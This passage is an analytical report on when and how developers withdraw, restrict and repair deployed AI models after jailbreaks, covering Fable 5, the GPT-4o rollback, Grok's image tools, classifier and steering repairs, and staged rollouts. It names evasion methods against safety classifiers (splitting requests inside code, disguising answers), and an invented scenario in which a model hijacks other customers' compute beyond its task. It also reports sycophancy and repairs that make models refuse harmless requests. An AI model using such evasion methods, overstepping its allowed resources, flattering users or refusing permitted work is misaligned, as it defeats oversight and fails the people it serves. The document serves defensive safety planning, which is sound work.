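This objection defeats any rule under which a jailbreak is enough to require withdrawal, but a narrower rule survives it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin only under four conditions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

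- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

A jailbreak that reliably gave novices expert help with a biological weapon could meet all four conditions if no other model offered the same help and users could manage without this one. The Fable 5 bypass would fail the last condition if r really was close to zero. A model that emergency services depend on may fail the second, because its users would care a great deal about losing it.

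The rule also doesn't always require withdrawal. The philosopher David Resnik proposes taking "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats, meaning measures that are effective, proportionate, realistic, cost-effective and consistently applied. Restrictions would often be enough by this standard. Fable 5's other defences count as well. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data on Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It also relies on monitoring to catch attacks that get past the classifiers, and effective monitoring raises m.

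If every new model carried an uncontrolled risk of catastrophe, halting releases would be right, even if companies had an interest in releasing them. But the case for a halt needs evidence that the risk is real and that stopping one developer would reduce it. For cyberattacks, the speed at which open-weight models catch up weakens the case that stopping one developer would help. A halt might achieve more against biological weapons, which Lbath and colleagues did not study.

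### Who should decide, and on what criteria

The developer can act fastest and usually knows most about m and k, and customers know most about c. But the developer loses revenue as soon as it withdraws the model, while other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't, so it has a motive to underestimate r. Officials have more of a motive to overestimate r, because the public may blame them for an attack they could have stopped but is less likely to notice work that users couldn't do.

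It makes sense to let the developer restrict or withdraw its model immediately, without asking anyone, because a mistaken withdrawal is usually easy to reverse. A decision to keep running a model with a potentially catastrophic vulnerability needs an outside check, because the harm from a mistake may be permanent. A government order to withdraw a model also needs an outside check, because the officials who give it don't bear the users' losses.

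The Ivanti order is a useful example for such a decision, whatever legal powers a government has over AI developers. It cited the law that allowed it and described how attackers had defeated the earlier protections. It also required agencies to reset and rebuild each device, upgrade the software, and replace exposed passwords and keys before bringing the product back. The order Anthropic received in June was much less specific.

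Criteria fixed in advance would make both kinds of decision faster. On June 10, two days before the Fable 5 order, CISA (2026), another part of the same government, published such criteria for ordinary software. It told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to fix low-risk ones later. The risk depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them.

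A developer could set similar conditions for withdrawal. For example, it might commit to withdrawing a model if outside testers confirm that a jailbreak gives attackers expert-level help they can't get elsewhere, and restrictions stop fewer than half of their attempts. Customers could then prepare, and managers wouldn't have to decide during a crisis how much danger is acceptable. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it doesn't specify when it would withdraw the model.

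Publishing criteria also lets attackers anticipate decisions. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) simulates defenders who can fix only some of their flaws at a time, and compares two rules for choosing which to fix first. A rule that put known exploited flaws first did better against attackers who behaved as they had before, by a margin equal to 3.0% of the loss under the existing policy. A rule that ranked flaws by a severity score did better, by 4.7%, when attackers could see the rule and adapt to it. The simulated costs were artificial and the ranking changed only under some conditions, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

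The result still counts against a rule of withdrawing a model only after confirmed misuse, since attackers who knew the rule would have more reason to hide what they were doing. An attacker might also publish a jailbreak to force a withdrawal, if the criteria made that easy. A developer could reduce both problems by basing its criteria on what testers can make the model do and requiring them to reproduce a jailbreak before it counts.

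## Taking a model out of service

A developer that decides to withdraw or restrict a model often has to do so within hours. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues published a toolkit for this, with a procedure modelled on a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. They drew much of their list of restrictions from earlier research, and expected staff at leading AI companies to know many of the tools already. But at the time, very little public work covered what a developer should do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous.

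### The 2023 toolkit

The toolkit divides the work into four stages:

- **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, writes down who does what, and agrees fallbacks with safety-critical customers.
- **Monitoring.** Staff retest the deployed model, watch how people use it, follow news and user reports, and separate real alarms from false ones.
- **Execution.** The developer cuts access, alerts the authorities and other companies where necessary, and moves critical customers to their fallbacks.
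- **Follow-up.** The developer repairs the model, decides whether to bring it back, and finds out why earlier testing missed the problem.

A threshold might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. If the developer found such evidence, it would call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to an older model until it had a fix.

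A developer can combine restrictions on users, features and uses. For example, it could let outside auditors fine-tune the full model while giving other customers a narrower version that they can't fine-tune. It could also limit how many applications customers build on the model, or stop the model from setting its own sub-goals in high-stakes settings.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented scenario in which a restriction fails. A user asks a model with internet access to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model hijacks other customers' requests, and between 1 and 2 a.m. about 15% of all answers are unrelated to the question. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users, but essential users keep getting unrelated answers at the same rate. By 5 a.m. the security team concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is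 asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down completely. Tests later show that the model itself was responsible.

### Why emergency shutdown is difficult

Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges have automatic shutdown systems because people may react too slowly. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But an automatic trigger that is too sensitive will take a model away from users needlessly, and staff who see too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

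Shutdown is also expensive for the developer. It can break customers' products and drive those customers to a less cautious competitor, and the cost grows as more businesses depend on the model. Contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime add pressure to restore a dangerous model early, so they should include an exception for emergencies.

O'Brien and colleagues also mention the mutual insurance clubs through which shipowners pool their largest losses. AI companies could form a similar club to compensate a member that has to withdraw a model. The club would need strict rules, because a company that expected compensation might test its models less carefully before release.

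### What developers have promised

METR counts nine company policies that set conditions for halting deployment, and most of them deal mainly with models not yet released. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy also covered deployed models. If the company could not give a model the required safeguards, or an adequate temporary substitute, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one.

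Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, promises to delay deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has yet to match them.

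Otherwise, the company "would strongly consider pausing". The new version took effect a week after Fable 5 came back, but none of its listed changes concern withdrawing a model over a jailbreak.

Other companies also keep broad discretion over whether to withdraw a model. xAI (2026), the company now called SpaceXAI, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if running it would unjustifiably increase a risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. For incidents after release, it promises teams that will "mitigate and contain" the problem but does not commit to withdrawing the model.

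In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that OpenAI will stop some work voluntarily, but it is weak evidence that the company would withdraw a popular model, because pausing training doesn't interrupt any customer's work.

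Some discretion is reasonable because no company can foresee every vulnerability, but these policies give customers almost no idea when they might lose access to a model. They also give staff little to cite if managers want to keep a dangerous model running.

### Who gives the order, and how much to cut

The developer should name in advance the people who can order a withdrawal, and their deputies, because those people may be asleep when an attack starts. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on deployment. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that role with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy.

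Toyota let any production worker stop the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon similarly let customer support staff remove defective products from sale. O'Brien and colleagues describe both arrangements without recommending how AI companies should divide authority. A reasonable compromise would let the security lead on duty suspend a model for a few hours, but require senior approval to extend the suspension or restore access.

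The developer should choose the narrowest restriction that stops the danger. If one account is misusing the model, it can ban the account, and if the attack needs web browsing, it can switch off browsing. It then has to try the attack again to check that the restriction works. In another of the invented scenarios, a company considers keeping its approved customers connected but withdraws the model from everyone because it decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

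The developer also needs a way to identify the users it wants to cut off, which Anthropic lacked when the government's order depended on users' nationality. When the cause of a serious problem is unknown, it's safer to cut off access widely first and then restore it in stages.

### Stopping work already under way

Blocking new sessions doesn't necessarily stop the ones already running. Ending an ordinary chat does little harm if the user can still read the conversation. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a long task can do more harm. If the agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, stopping it may leave the records split between the old database and the new one.

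How quickly to stop agents depends on the vulnerability. If the danger comes only from users who jailbreak the model, the developer can give everyone else's agents perhaps an hour to reach a safe stopping point and save their work. If hidden text on a website can take control of an agent, or training has planted a harmful behaviour, the developer should cut off email, payments and other tools immediately, because every further step is a risk, and leave people to finish or undo the work.

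The tools often belong to the customer, whose software sends requests to the model and acts on the answers. The developer can then only stop answering requests. Its error message should make clear that it has withdrawn the model, since software that treats the error as a brief outage may keep retrying for days.

### Reaching every copy

Fable 5 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own products. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record every organisation that can access a model, how it does so, and whether it holds the parameters. Contracts should require partners with their own copies to withdraw the model when the developer orders it. Rehearsing withdrawals with each partner, at night as well as during office hours, would also help.

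Copies on customers' own machines are harder to withdraw. The developer may have to rely on the customer to switch the model off, unless the model has a built-in control, such as a licence key that the developer must keep renewing. Even then, a determined customer might be able to disable the control.

To confirm that access has ended, the developer should send test requests through every route, including the website, the app, each cloud and region, and any versions that customers have fine-tuned. Recorded usage should also fall to zero. If it doesn't, something is still using the model, perhaps a forgotten overnight job.

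### Keeping evidence and telling users

Investigators need the model's parameters, the system prompt and classifiers in use at the time, and the logs of users' prompts and the model's responses. Destroying the model and its data might make sense if thieves were about to steal the model, but investigators would then be unable to find the cause or test a repair.

Routine deletion can cause a similar loss. If a developer keeps logs for only 30 days, the earliest evidence may be deleted during a withdrawal that takes a few weeks. The developer should therefore pause deletion of the relevant records and limit who can read them.

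The developer should contact safety-critical customers first and personally, then businesses, then individual subscribers, for whom an email and a public notice may be enough. Each notice should explain what has stopped working, what can replace it and when the next update will come, without giving enough detail for others to repeat the attack. Some customers may also be due refunds or credits, and the developer should settle those terms before releasing the model so that the cost doesn't discourage it from acting.

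The first notice should also state the conditions, even provisional ones, for returning the model to service. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to settle for whatever its first repair achieves. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for returning a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside auditors involved if possible. If no repair is good enough, the model should stay out of service.

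### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. The rollback began on Monday and reached free users first, then paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). The faulty version was therefore fully in service for about three days before the rollback began, and removing it took another day. OpenAI had the previous version ready, but it moved users back gradually to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

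OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas this update could harm people who were using ChatGPT as intended. The trial with a small group of users in effect measured whether they liked the new version, and people often like being agreed with.

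OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice.

### How a rollback can restore old flaws

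An update usually contains several changes, and a rollback removes the good ones along with the bad. The GPT-4o update, for example, also included work on memory and fresher data. If an update fixes a jailbreak but introduces a different fault, rolling it back restores the jailbreak, and attackers may still have the prompts that worked.

In FAR.AI's July tests, Grok 4.3 was easier to jailbreak into helping with biological weapons than Grok 4.5. Going back to Grok 4.3 because of an unrelated fault in Grok 4.5 would probably have made biological misuse easier.

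The older version may also have the flaw that prompted the rollback, especially if the flaw comes from training that both versions share. In the antiviral scenario, the company therefore refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour. Before users get the earlier version, a developer should test it against the new attack and all the old ones on file. The developer can often keep the newest classifiers in front of the old model, but it has to test that combination too, since it may have tuned the classifiers to a different model's answers.

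### xAI's restriction of Grok's image tools

In January 2026, xAI restricted one feature of Grok and left the rest of the chatbot running. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that people had been using Grok's image tools to digitally undress women and children in photographs, producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. On January 9, the company limited image generation on X, its sister social network, to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still let people make images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

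On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reported that the restriction also applied to paying subscribers, and that X was blocking the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. The company kept image tools on X limited to subscribers so that it could hold anyone who abused them accountable.

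Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time.

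The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, and xAI would not say whether it had changed anything in between. After the restriction, Grok's public account on X no longer produced the images in such large numbers. That probably spared many people from public humiliation, but anyone could still make the images privately in the chatbot and post them elsewhere. xAI could have switched off all editing of photographs of people until the chatbot reliably refused these requests. This would have blocked many harmless edits, but probably hardly anyone relied on those for their safety.

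### Why an open-weight model can't be recalled

All of these measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. The developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's parameters, and loses it if someone steals and publishes a closed model's parameters. Anyone with a copy can run it without contacting the developer, duplicate it, and decline every update.

The developer can still withdraw the version it hosts itself, take down the official download and ask other sites to remove theirs. These steps slow the spread to new users, at least those who don't know where to find another copy. The developer can also warn known users and publish a repaired version.

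A repaired version helps more when the vulnerability endangers the model's users than when it endangers other people. A company whose customer-service agent obeys hidden instructions in emails will probably install the new version if it works as well as the old one, but someone using the model to plan an attack will keep the old version.

Cloud providers offer a second point of control. Most large-scale AI use runs on their machines because big models need many expensive chips. In an appendix drawing on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and keep a direct line to law enforcement. A developer that found a dangerous flaw could then ask providers to look for customers running the model at scale and cut off those misusing it.

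This could hinder a large fraud or hacking operation, but not someone running a small model on a single computer. Even in the cloud, a provider may find it hard to verify which model a customer is running, and investigators may struggle to trace an attack to the right provider.

A developer has far more control over a model before it publishes the parameters. It could first offer the model only through its own service for several months while outsiders look for vulnerabilities, and withdraw it if they find a serious one. This would delay some of the research and customisation that open models allow, and flaws could still surface later, but the developer could repair those found during this period before anyone downloaded a copy it could not recall.

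## Building and releasing a repair

A developer can repair a vulnerability inside the model or in the layers around it. A change to an outer layer is usually quicker to build and easier to undo, but the dangerous behaviour stays in the model, where a new attack may bring it out again. It often makes sense to release a quick block first and replace it with a more thorough repair after testing.

### Where to make the repair

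| Place | Time to build | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Products whose system prompt the developer writes | Changes in tone or in unrelated answers |
| Safety classifier | Hours for a simple pattern rule, days to weeks for a retrained classifier | Every model version that runs behind it | False positives, extra computing cost |
| Learned prefix | Hours | One model, including copies whose owners install the prefix | Weaker earlier fixes, sometimes poorer answers |
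| Internal activations | Probably hours to days | One model, if the operator can change its internal signals | Refusals of harmless requests, sometimes a loss of general ability |
| Fine-tuning | A day or more | Everyone who moves to the new version | Unexpected changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Everyone who moves to the new version | Possible changes in almost everything, so testing starts again |

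These times are rough estimates. The figures for prefixes and fine-tuning come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, and a frontier model would probably take longer.

A new instruction in the system prompt works best when users aren't trying to bypass it, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Arif and colleagues tried a plain safety instruction on three small models that they had trained to be too compliant. The share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers fell from about 70% to between 28% and 57%, but every jailbreak attack still succeeded.

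Fine-tuning and retraining can change the behaviour in the model itself. This matters most for planted behaviour, because a classifier can stop such behaviour only if it recognises the trigger or the harmful answer. Retraining takes so long, though, that users would need other protection in the meantime.

### How Anthropic repaired its classifiers

In Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers, one read the user's request and another read the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past them. Some testers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, scattered them through a computer program, and told the model to put them together. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that it looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer.

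Such tricks often made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Because the size of the drop varied, attackers may be able to find disguises that harm the model's answers less.

Anthropic's repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. The new rate is less than half the old one, although two findings are too few to measure it precisely. The new design needed about 50% more computing power.

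Anthropic arranged its classifiers in two stages to reduce the cost. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which either blocks it or lets it through. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one only leads to a second check. In an early version, the small classifier passed on about 10% of traffic and cost about a third as much to run as the large one. The two-stage system therefore cost about 43% as much (1/3 + 0.1) as running the large classifier on every exchange.

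The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. This is a simple formula that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each word:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier and combines that classifier's score with the probe's.

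According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Over a month, it flagged 0.05% of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so false positives probably made up a little less than 0.05% of traffic.

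Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak in the version without probes. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

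Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that follow a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. When someone reports a new technique, the company can revise the rules, add examples and retrain the classifier without changing the model. In June, it built and released Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier in under three weeks. A probe, however, reads the model's activations, so the developer has to check it again, and perhaps retrain it, after any change to the model's parameters.

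### Policy patching

Arif and colleagues call their learned prefix a "policy patch". A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch puts 50 more lists in front of the user's input. Their values are learned in training and don't stand for any words. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has about 205,000, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

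The training requires a second, safer model. The patch first learns to reproduce the safer model's answers. It then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to make the safer answer more likely. Both steps were necessary, because imitation alone left toxicity close to its original level and training on pairs alone made the text much less fluent. The safer model can come from a different company, because the method uses only its answers.

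| What the researchers measured | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that drew at least one toxic answer in 25 tries | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% |
| | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% |
| Sentences with gendered words, in answers about people's work | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 1% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 0% |
| Harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer | Gemma2-9B | 68% | 0% |
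| | Mistral-7B | 70% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68% | 0% |

The patches against harmful requests also stopped all the jailbreaks that had defeated the plain instruction. Training the toxicity patch took about 1.7 GPU hours, compared with about 96 for the safer version of Llama-2 that it imitated. The patch is a 4.7-megabyte file, while the full model takes up 13 gigabytes. Its small size makes it attractive to people who run their own copies of a model.

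The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because a patch that made a model refuse everything would also score zero, and Arif and colleagues report no test of how often the patched models refused harmless requests. Some of their examples also suggest that the patches made answers less relevant. Given one sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, patched Vicuna-7B continued both in almost the same words, describing a sociable person who enjoys travelling.

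Aya's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. The toxic share for patched Llama-2-7B was higher in the two experiments described earlier than in the table. Later training against gender bias weakened the toxicity patch, even with old examples mixed in. A policy patch therefore looks most useful as a stopgap that the developer retests after every change.

### What a repair does to similar requests

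Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to test whether a repaired model still answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, removed duplicates and unclear prompts, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, an automatic checker, flagged 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model then ranked each model's answers by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 and kept 50.

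This gave 400 confirmed failures. About 39% concern weapons, 36% cyberattacks, and the rest other crime, fraud and abuse. Most of the prompts (241 of 309) appear in the final set for only one model, so a list of one model's failures is a poor guide to repairing another.

For each failure, Canesse and colleagues used a language model to write 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request in a different form: ten paraphrases, two translations, three with different punctuation, one with the capitals reversed, and three with mistakes in spelling or grammar. The other ten are harmless. Five copy the structure of the original prompt, and five reuse its alarming words. If the original asked how to break into a neighbour's car, a prompt with the same structure might ask how to wash a neighbour's car, and one with the same words might ask how common car break-ins are.

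PatchBench gives each repair two scores:

Harmful requests blocked = refusals of the original prompt and its 19 variants ÷ 20

Harmless requests spared = answers to the 10 harmless neighbours ÷ 10

Separate scores are useful because a model that refused everything would get 100% for blocking and 0% for sparing.

All four repair methods shift the model's activations towards a pattern associated with refusing. The simplest calculates the new activations as h′ = h + αr, where h is the original activations, r is the refusal pattern and α sets the strength of the shift.

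- **AST** applies the same shift to every prompt.
- **CAST** applies the shift only if the prompt's activations look enough like those of known harmful prompts.
- **AlphaSteer** calculates a different shift for each prompt, in a way that should give almost no shift for harmless ones.
- **AdaSteer** varies the strength for each prompt and adds a second shift that counteracts refusals of harmless ones.

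The table shows averages for four small models, then results for Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. The researchers gave the exam, a general knowledge test, only to the small models.

| Method | Harmful blocked (small models) | Harmless spared (small models) | Change in exam score, in points | Harmful blocked (Scout) | Harmless spared (Scout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 30.4% | 98.4% | – | 18.0% | 98.6% |
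| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 | 73.6% | 84.2% |

On the small models, AST blocked the most harmful requests but also refused nearly half the harmless ones. A developer would probably notice, because the exam score fell sharply too. The damage from CAST is much easier to miss. On Gemma 4B, the exam score fell by only half a point, while the share of harmless neighbours the model answered dropped from 98.8% to 76.8%. Exam questions presumably look so unlike harmful requests that they rarely trigger the shift. The earlier example from Llama-3.1-8B also came from CAST.

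Testing a repair on a narrow set of harmless prompts can also miss wrongful refusals that the repair causes. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B still answered most of the harmless prompts that reused alarming words, but it refused many of those that copied the original prompt's structure. A developer that tested only prompts with alarming words would have missed most of the wrongful refusals.

On Llama-4-Scout, AST went from the worst method at sparing harmless requests to almost the best, and AlphaSteer went from best to worst. A developer therefore has to test methods on its own model instead of choosing one from published averages.

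The real side effects may be somewhat worse than these figures suggest. WildGuard agreed with human judges on 92.6% of a sample of 202 answers, and most of its mistakes were missed refusals. Canesse and colleagues also chose each method's settings using prompts of the same kinds as those in the final test. A developer repairing a model overnight might not have such prompts. The same neighbour test would work for a new classifier or a policy patch.

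### Releasing the repair in stages

Even a well-tested repair may behave differently with real users. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how Cisco releases updates to the filters it sells for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. They worry most that a retrained filter will suddenly block something a customer's product depends on.

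Cisco never edits a released version. It installs the new version beside the old one and chooses which one handles each customer's requests. If the new version causes trouble, Cisco can switch the customer back immediately because the old version is still running.

For an urgent threat, Cisco's staff write a signature, a rule that matches particular patterns in the text. They run it on all their stored prompts, compare the results with those of the previous rules, test the complete filter, and then release it gradually. A signature is quick to write and its effects are fairly predictable, but an attacker may get past it by rewording the prompt. It serves mainly as protection until a retrained filter is ready.

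Releasing a retrained filter takes days to weeks. Staff examine the requests on which the old and new versions disagree and correct any systematic mistakes. The new version then runs in shadow mode, where it processes live requests and records what it would have blocked, while the old version still decides what to block. Anthropic used a shadow run to measure the 0.05% flag rate of its two-stage system. Finally, Cisco moves customers to the new version a few at a time. Swanda and colleagues do not report how many bad updates this process has caught.

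A shadow run is less informative for a repaired model than for a filter because users never reply to the hidden answers, so the run misses faults that appear only later in a conversation. It also roughly doubles the computation needed, since every request gets a second answer. The developer also has to keep the shadow copy from using real tools, or it might send duplicate emails.

A gradual rollout fills some of these gaps if it lasts long enough. Suppose an update doubles the false positives from 5 to 10 in every 10,000 requests, and the developer routes 1% of a million daily requests to the updated model. On the first day, the developer would expect about 10 false positives instead of 5, a difference that could well be chance. After a week, it would expect about 70 instead of 35, which is much less likely to be chance.

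During a gradual release, anyone still on the old version remains exposed. If the developer moves 10% of its traffic each day, starting immediately, the total exposure over ten days is the same as leaving all traffic on the old version for 4.5 days. An attacker with several accounts could also keep trying until one of them reaches the old version. For a severe vulnerability, the developer should move faster or restrict users still on the old version.

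### The CrowdStrike outage

Skipping the stages is risky even for a small, urgent update. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released such an update to help its software detect attacks on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21. The software tried to read data that wasn't there, and the computers crashed.

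CrowdStrike had checked the update, but its checking program was also designed for 21 fields. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because they accepted any value in the last field. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) acknowledges that nobody had specifically tested an update that needed a particular value there.

Many computers were working again within hours, but getting about 99% of them back online took ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The company now sends such updates to one group of computers, or ring, at a time and checks for problems before moving on to the next, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) reports. If it had done this in July, the first ring would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

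A developer can undo a bad update to a hosted model much faster, but a classifier that blocked every request would still stop every customer's work at the same time.

### Customers who stay on an old version

Many businesses, with good reason, pin their software to a particular version of a model, so that it keeps using that version when a newer one comes out. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that a provider may change a model or its hidden system prompt without telling customers. The same request can then produce a different answer, which undermines the customer's earlier tests and makes past decisions hard to explain to an auditor.

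But a customer pinned to an old version also misses any repair to the model's parameters. Suppose a new version stops 99% of attacks, while 30% of traffic stays on an old version that stops none. If attackers split their attempts between the two versions in the same proportions as the traffic, the repair stops about 69% of them. If anyone with an account can choose the old version, attackers will choose it, and the repair stops almost nothing.

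A classifier avoids this problem if the developer puts it in front of every version. Pinned customers then get the protection without switching versions, but they may also get new false positives in a product they expected to stay the same. The developer should warn them and explain how to recognise the response to a blocked request, so that their software doesn't treat it as an ordinary answer.

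If only changing the model's parameters will fix the flaw, the developer has to set a date for withdrawing the old version. The date should depend on how severe the flaw is and how long customers need to test the new version. Until then, the developer can limit the old version to existing customers, so that an attacker can't open a new account to use it.

### The August 2026 biology update

A developer may also loosen a safeguard after release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

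The blocking frustrated users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it became a running joke and that some people's sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests and lets through many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

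The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, including those for requests that the classifier correctly blocked. It doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose 100 of every million biology requests are harmful, and the old classifier caught 99 of them while the new one catches 90. Missed requests would rise from 1 to 10 per million, but total fallbacks could still fall by 85%.

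Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends, but it gave no miss rate for either version. To judge the update, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses when both are tested on the same set, including some requests that testers disguised as ordinary research.

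## What it takes to certify that an update is safe

A developer that calls an update certified may base that claim on a mathematical proof, a statistical bound or an independent tester's judgement. A proof establishes that a property holds in every case it covers. A statistical bound uses a sample of tests to estimate the updated model's maximum failure rate, with a stated chance of being wrong. A judgement is the opinion of skilled people who have examined or attacked the system. The government researchers who called Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong were giving a judgement. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier was a test result. Readers could derive a statistical bound from it only if they knew how many tests Anthropic ran and how it chose them.

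### Proving that an update does no new damage

The safe region that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute for updates rests on an exact definition. Let φ be a score for which lower is better, such as the share of wrong answers on an existing task, and let δ be the limit on its average. An updating method is δ-safe if

average φ of the model with parameters θ + u ≤ δ

for every change u that the method could make to the current parameters θ. This has to hold whatever data the method trains on, including data chosen by an attacker.

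The region is called a "locally invariant domain". It must be connected and contain the current parameters, and every point in it must meet the requirement. The developer can train the model by any method. If the result lies outside the region, the developer moves it to the nearest point inside, a step called projection.

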